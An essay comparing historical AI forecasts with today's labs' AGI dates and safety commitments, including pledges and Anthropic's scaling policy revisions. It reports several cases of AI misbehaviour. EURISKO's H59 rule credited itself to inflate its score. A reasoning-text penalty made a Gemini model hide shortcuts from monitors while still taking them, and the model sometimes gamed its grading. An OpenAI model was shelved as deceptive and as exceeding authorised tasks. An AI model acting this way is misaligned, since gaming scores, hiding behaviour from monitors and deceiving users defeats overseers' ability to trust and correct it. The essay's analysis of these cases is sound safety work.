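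Two years later, researchers held a panel on the subject at the field's main American conference. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) prints the discussion. Drew McDermott of Yale opened it by describing "deep unease" among people who had been in AI for more than about four years. They feared that expectations were too high and would "eventually result in disaster". McDermott called this disaster an "AI winter", and thought researchers could prevent it by disciplining themselves and educating the public.

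According to *A History of AI*, companies were then filling AI groups with people who had read one book and attended a one-day tutorial. McDermott asked the audience to imagine that within five years the big strategic investments had produced nothing and every start-up had failed. DARPA cancelled its driverless vehicle less than four years after he spoke.

The warning did not stop builders from making promises. Restraint would have helped the field as a whole, but a builder who gave a funder a cautious date risked losing the money to someone who gave an earlier one. Even if every researcher was honest, funders would tend to pick the optimists.

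The pressure to raise money has, if anything, grown stronger, since the labs need far more of it than any symbolic project did. It doesn't explain all of today's short timelines, since those of the independent AI Futures Project are just as short. OpenAI's publication of its loss figures is only modest evidence of candour. As Pachocki acknowledges, competitors can see from them where the company stands, but a graph of accelerating progress is also good publicity.

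### What a discount does to a date

Some causes of the old misses have weakened more than others. Labs now have a measured trend and systems that already do useful work across many subjects, but they still judge their own projects, share one approach and raise money. It would be odd to treat them exactly like the builders of the 1960s or to ignore that record completely. The arithmetic below illustrates how much the weight given to that record matters, and its dates are not forecasts.

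In April 2025, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were predicting AGI within about five years, or by about 2030. If old projects took four times as long as predicted, as with Simon's chess prediction, and the same delay applied now, the five years would become twenty and the date would move to about 2045.

If the reference class gives half its weight to the old projects, with a ratio of 4, and half to recent lab forecasts, with a ratio of 1.5, the combined ratio is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 2.75. Five years then become 13.75, and the date is January 2039.

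| Weight on old projects | Combined ratio | Years from April 2025 | Resulting date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 20 | April 2045 |
| 50% | 2.75 | 13.75 | January 2039 |
| 25% | 2.125 | 10.6 | Late 2035 |
| 0% | 1.5 | 7.5 | October 2032 |

Both ratios are uncertain. Most of the old AGI forecasts give only a lower limit on the ratio, so 4 may be too low. It may also be too high for builders in general, because these forecasts come from the most confident ones. The figure of 1.5 is based on a few recent forecasts, some of which also give only a lower limit.

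OpenAI says it met its goal of an automated research intern on time, which should change the weights. If forecasters of the old kind would meet such a short-term target half the time, and better forecasters three-quarters of the time, the chance that OpenAI is of the old kind falls from 50% to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.75), or 40%. The combined ratio becomes 2.5, and the date moves to October 2037, only fifteen months earlier than before. The change is small because old projects sometimes met their short-term targets too, as DARPA's vehicle did.

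A single combined date also hides the disagreement between the groups. On these numbers, someone who gives each group half the weight thinks AGI is about equally likely to come around 2032 or around 2045, and January 2039 is just the midpoint.

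## What builders claimed about safety, then and now

The record of missed dates is some reason to discount the labs' dates for AGI, but almost no reason to discount their safety claims. A safety claim is a builder's statement that a system is safe, or that the builder will make it safe by a given time or handle it under stated rules. No AGI project before deep learning built a system capable enough to test its main safety claims, which were about machines that would rewrite themselves or outthink their makers.

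Some early builders saw the safety problem. When I. J. Good forecast an ultraintelligent machine in 1965, he added the condition that it be docile enough to tell people how to control it, but he gave no method for making it docile.

### EURISKO and the early plans

The most useful early evidence comes from EURISKO, a program that nobody thought dangerous. Lenat wrote it before Cyc, and it invented its own heuristics and scored each one for its worth. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat reported that one of the first rules the program invented, H59, quickly reached nearly the highest possible score. He was excited but could not see what made the rule so good. Close monitoring showed that whenever the program made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

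The program gave a rule credit when the rule's name appeared on a good discovery. Nobody had written H59 to cheat, but adding its name to a discovery was much easier than making one. AI researchers now call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture.

Lenat found this kind of trick particularly hard to prevent because the rules had full access to EURISKO's code and could have changed any safeguard he added. He eventually put a small amount of code in a "meta-level" that the rest of the program could not modify. This stopped the rules from changing the scoring, but it could not correct a poor choice of what to score.

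Another problem arose during what Lenat called a "daring but ill-advised experiment", when EURISKO created a rule that all machine-made rules were terrible and should be deleted. The rule was itself machine-made, and by luck it was among the first that EURISKO deleted, which solved the problem.

Lenat had also hoped that EURISKO would improve the code that controlled its own work, but its changes always caused bugs. It programmed too badly to become dangerous by rewriting itself, so we can learn little from its history about a machine that could rewrite itself well. Its history does show that reward hacking can appear in a very simple system. Lenat caught H59 because its score looked too good and because he could read the rule. A modern neural network is harder to check by reading because it consists of billions of numbers instead of readable rules.

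Later builders planned for safety but never got to try their plans. OpenCog's 2011 roadmap put its review of goal stability, or whether a system keeps its original goals as it changes itself, in the same stage as human-level AGI. A team following that schedule would learn whether the goals were stable at about the time the answer began to matter. EURISKO's author already had a system to study thirty years earlier, which weakens one reply OpenCog's builders could make, that nobody can study the goals of a mind that doesn't exist yet.

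Yudkowsky made safety part of the design. In his 2001 proposal for a "Friendly AI", the machine would treat its programmers' description of its goals as possibly mistaken evidence of what they meant, which would give it a reason to accept corrections. Nobody built the machine, so his claim that such a design would stay friendly remains untested.

### Solving alignment by a date

Today's labs have made safety forecasts with deadlines. In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* set a goal of solving "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment" within four years. Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend. OpenAI wrote that its existing methods would not work on systems much smarter than people, because those methods depend on people judging what a system does.

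OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a person, then use huge amounts of computing to multiply its work. To check the first one, OpenAI would use AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems, and search automatically for bad behaviour and suspicious internal workings. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its methods detected them.

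The deadline is July 2027, so it is too early to say whether OpenAI will meet its goal. The goal is better defined than most of the old forecasts because, according to a footnote, solving the problem includes convincing the machine learning and safety community that OpenAI has solved it. This leaves the judgement to people outside the company, though OpenAI doesn't specify which people.

OpenAI looks unlikely to meet the goal on time. It disbanded the team in May 2024, after both its leaders left. Its current date for a true automated AI researcher is March 2028, eight months after the deadline for solving alignment, which that researcher was supposed to help with. An automated researcher that works only on alignment might come sooner, and OpenAI says it already has an automated research intern. Even so, little time would remain for the intern's successors to do the work and for outsiders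 to check it.

OpenAI also promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", a target for inputs rather than results. If the company's computing power grew tenfold over the four years, 20% of the 2023 amount would be only 2% of the later total. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team never received the promised share.

In April 2025, Dario Amodei set Anthropic a narrower goal in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, writing that the company aimed by 2027 to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network. Most individual neurons are hard to interpret because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, and each neuron takes part in many of them. Researchers therefore use a technique called a sparse autoencoder to find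 combinations of neurons that each correspond to one concept, or "feature".

Researchers can then trace how features affect one another. When someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but Amodei thought even a small model might hold a billion concepts or more, which would mean Anthropic had found about 3% at most.

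It will be hard to tell whether Anthropic has met the goal, because nobody can know that a tool finds *most* of a model's problems without knowing how many there are. One way around this is to plant flaws. Anthropic had one team put a flaw into a model and asked other teams to find it, and several did, some with the help of interpretability tools. But a tool that finds 18 of 20 planted flaws might still miss the kinds nobody thought to plant.

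Amodei acknowledged that powerful AI might arrive years before anyone could examine it properly. He bet strongly on a full "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035, but thought AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027.

### Pledges to two governments

Companies have also promised to follow certain rules, and most of the deadlines have passed. In 2023 fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence from each company up to the end of 2024. The average score was 54%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had had only a few months to comply, scored lowest, at 13%.

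Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its maker's restrictions. The average score here was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies got zero.

These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. Wang and colleagues gave no credit without public proof, although only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A company with excellent security may have good reasons not to describe it, and some signatories hardly develop models. A company that scored zero may therefore have kept its word, but the public can't tell.

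The White House pledge also had a gap, because the original version covered only models more powerful than any then released. OpenAI later gave a similar reason for not publishing a safety report on GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". Fortune reported that OpenAI was promoting GPT-4.1 at the time as more capable than its earlier GPT-4o.

The pledges companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 went further. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the companies agreed to define which risks would be intolerable and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below that level. Each was to publish a framework explaining how it would do this.

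Twenty companies eventually signed, and by November 2025 eight of them had not published the promised framework, though publishing a document is about the easiest kind of promise to keep. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published nothing, including France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu AI. It adds that IBM had only summarised its existing practices and that Samsung's framework covered AI running on devices.

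The published frameworks are hard to use as a check on the companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria drawn partly from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which may be natural in a young field. A more serious problem was that many commitments were too vague for outsiders to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept them. Many old AGI forecasts are also too vague to check.

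Some safety commitments are specific enough to check. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. This appeared to break promises Google had made to the White House and at the Seoul AI summit. Google replied that the model had gone through testing before release. When Google later published the card, an AI governance expert told Fortune it was meagre and worrisome.

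### How Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023. It consisted of if-then commitments. For example, if a model became able to help somebody make a biological weapon, Anthropic would need stronger protection against misuse and theft before going further, and would pause if it could not put that protection in place. The changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and outside analysis show how the policy later changed.

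| Version | Date | Main changes to the commitments |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Pause if safeguards for the next level of ability are not ready |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | General assessments replace fixed tests, and Anthropic may relax safeguards if a competitor lacks them |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | No promise to define tests for the next level in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Security standard no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
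| 3.0 | February 2026 | No commitment to pause, but public safety goals and regular risk reports |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | At least 200 staff, no longer all with regular clearance, see fully unredacted risk reports, and Anthropic must disclose redactions |

Not every change weakened the policy. Version 2.0 added a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, and an April 2026 revision let the trust that oversees Anthropic request outside reviews. In May 2025, Anthropic kept its promise to introduce stronger safeguards for models that might help make chemical or biological weapons, but it narrowed the security standard the same month.

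Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for dropping the pause. If it stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. Some of the strictest security measures might be impossible for any company without government help. The thresholds had also proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models had been released before the results came in.

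One such trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026), tested models from summer 2025 but did not appear until February 2026. It found that help from the models made no significant difference to how many of 153 novices completed a core set of laboratory tasks.

According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, another problem with the old policy was that Anthropic had an incentive not to announce that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing it would trigger burdensome measures or a pause. They disliked the new version at first but came to think it better to admit the limits of a promise than to retain one the company would not honour. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and existing safeguards stayed in place. But they note that Anthropic now sets its own goals, judges its own progress and largely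 decides what to leave out of its reports.

Many outsiders were much more critical. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many people who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. Anthropic can answer that the policy always contained an exception. The 2023 version allowed for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and the 2024 version widened the exception to cover competitors without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund accept this but add that Anthropic let people think the promise was binding.

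Anthropic's promise to pause would count as untested if it were scored as a forecast, since Anthropic says the situation it feared had not yet arisen. But people value a commitment because it will hold when it becomes hard to keep, and withdrawing the promise before that situation arose removed this assurance.

Anthropic may soon reach the automated research threshold in its current policy. The threshold is met if the pace of AI progress doubles, automation plausibly explains much of the change, and further acceleration looks likely. METR roughly estimates that Anthropic's pace has doubled, largely because of AI, which would put the company close to the threshold. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed it, and wrote in July that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

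### Why a false safety claim can stay hidden

When Musk's deadline for AGI passed at the end of 2025, anybody could see that he had missed it. A company's claim that a particular model is safe has no deadline by which it can be judged. If nothing goes wrong, the model may be safe, or nobody may yet have met the conditions in which it fails. A warning that a model is dangerous is also hard to disprove, because its author can always say that the disaster has not happened yet.

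Testing helps less than one might expect. Suppose a model passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate were 0.3%, it would still have about a 5% chance (0.997^1000) of passing them all. The tests therefore can't comfortably rule out that rate, which would mean 3,000 failures a day if people used the model a million times a day. To rule out one failure in a million uses with the same confidence, the company would need about three million tests without a failure.

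That calculation also assumes the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Amodei compared watching a model's behaviour for signs of deceit to asking people whether they are terrorists, which might reveal something but is obviously unreliable. Anthropic's current policy makes no guarantees about a technology that may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing".

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, which Google published in October 2026, gives an example. Developers read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. In one training run, Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to this text. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, which would have looked like an improvement to anyone who read only the reasoning. But the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

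Under the penalty, the model wrote about shortcuts less but kept taking them. This is another form of H59's trick, because training rewards whatever raises the score. It is harder to catch, because Lenat could read exactly what H59 did, whereas Google's penalty made the text that developers rely on less informative. Google cited the episode to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. It also reported that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, though in rare cases during training the model tried to game its grading.

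Companies publish many of their statements about particular models in system cards, which are longer versions of model cards. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) treats that model as able to give significant help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, so it needs the stronger safeguards. In November Anthropic judged that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that the tests would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand. If he is right, even an accurate card can give little warning about the next model.

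### Reasons to believe the labs

A company's tests are more believable when a model can fail them and the company acts on the result. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

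This is better evidence than a written policy, because OpenAI gave up a planned release in a very competitive market. But it shows less about how the company would treat a danger that customers can't see. An agent that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so OpenAI had both safety and business reasons to hold it back. A harder test would be a model that customers loved but only the safety staff distrusted.

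Outsiders can also look at evidence that companies keep from the public. For its review of a 2025 pilot report on risks from Anthropic's models, METR drew on internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. For its review of a February 2026 risk report, it used a version that included five passages withheld from the public, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark each conclusion that depended on such material, so readers know which ones they must take on trust.

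In October 2026 Anthropic went further and gave six METR staff access much like that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks, which is a little flattering because those examiners have legal authority, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. Anthropic can't veto the METR staff's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

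In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. These terms are still better than the veto DARPA wanted over the history of its Strategic Computing programme.

A redaction is less worrying if an independent reviewer can say whether it matters. Under its policy, Anthropic asks outside reviewers of its risk reports to judge whether the public version omits anything important to their disagreements with the company. The reviewers may also publish concerns about Anthropic's conduct. A separate yearly review is supposed to check whether the company followed its own procedures, but not whether those procedures kept the risk low.

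Publication delays matter more for a safety report than for a history. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, less than ten weeks after the news that it had shelved GPT-6.1. If an evaluator's warning about one model were delayed that long, people might already be using the next one.
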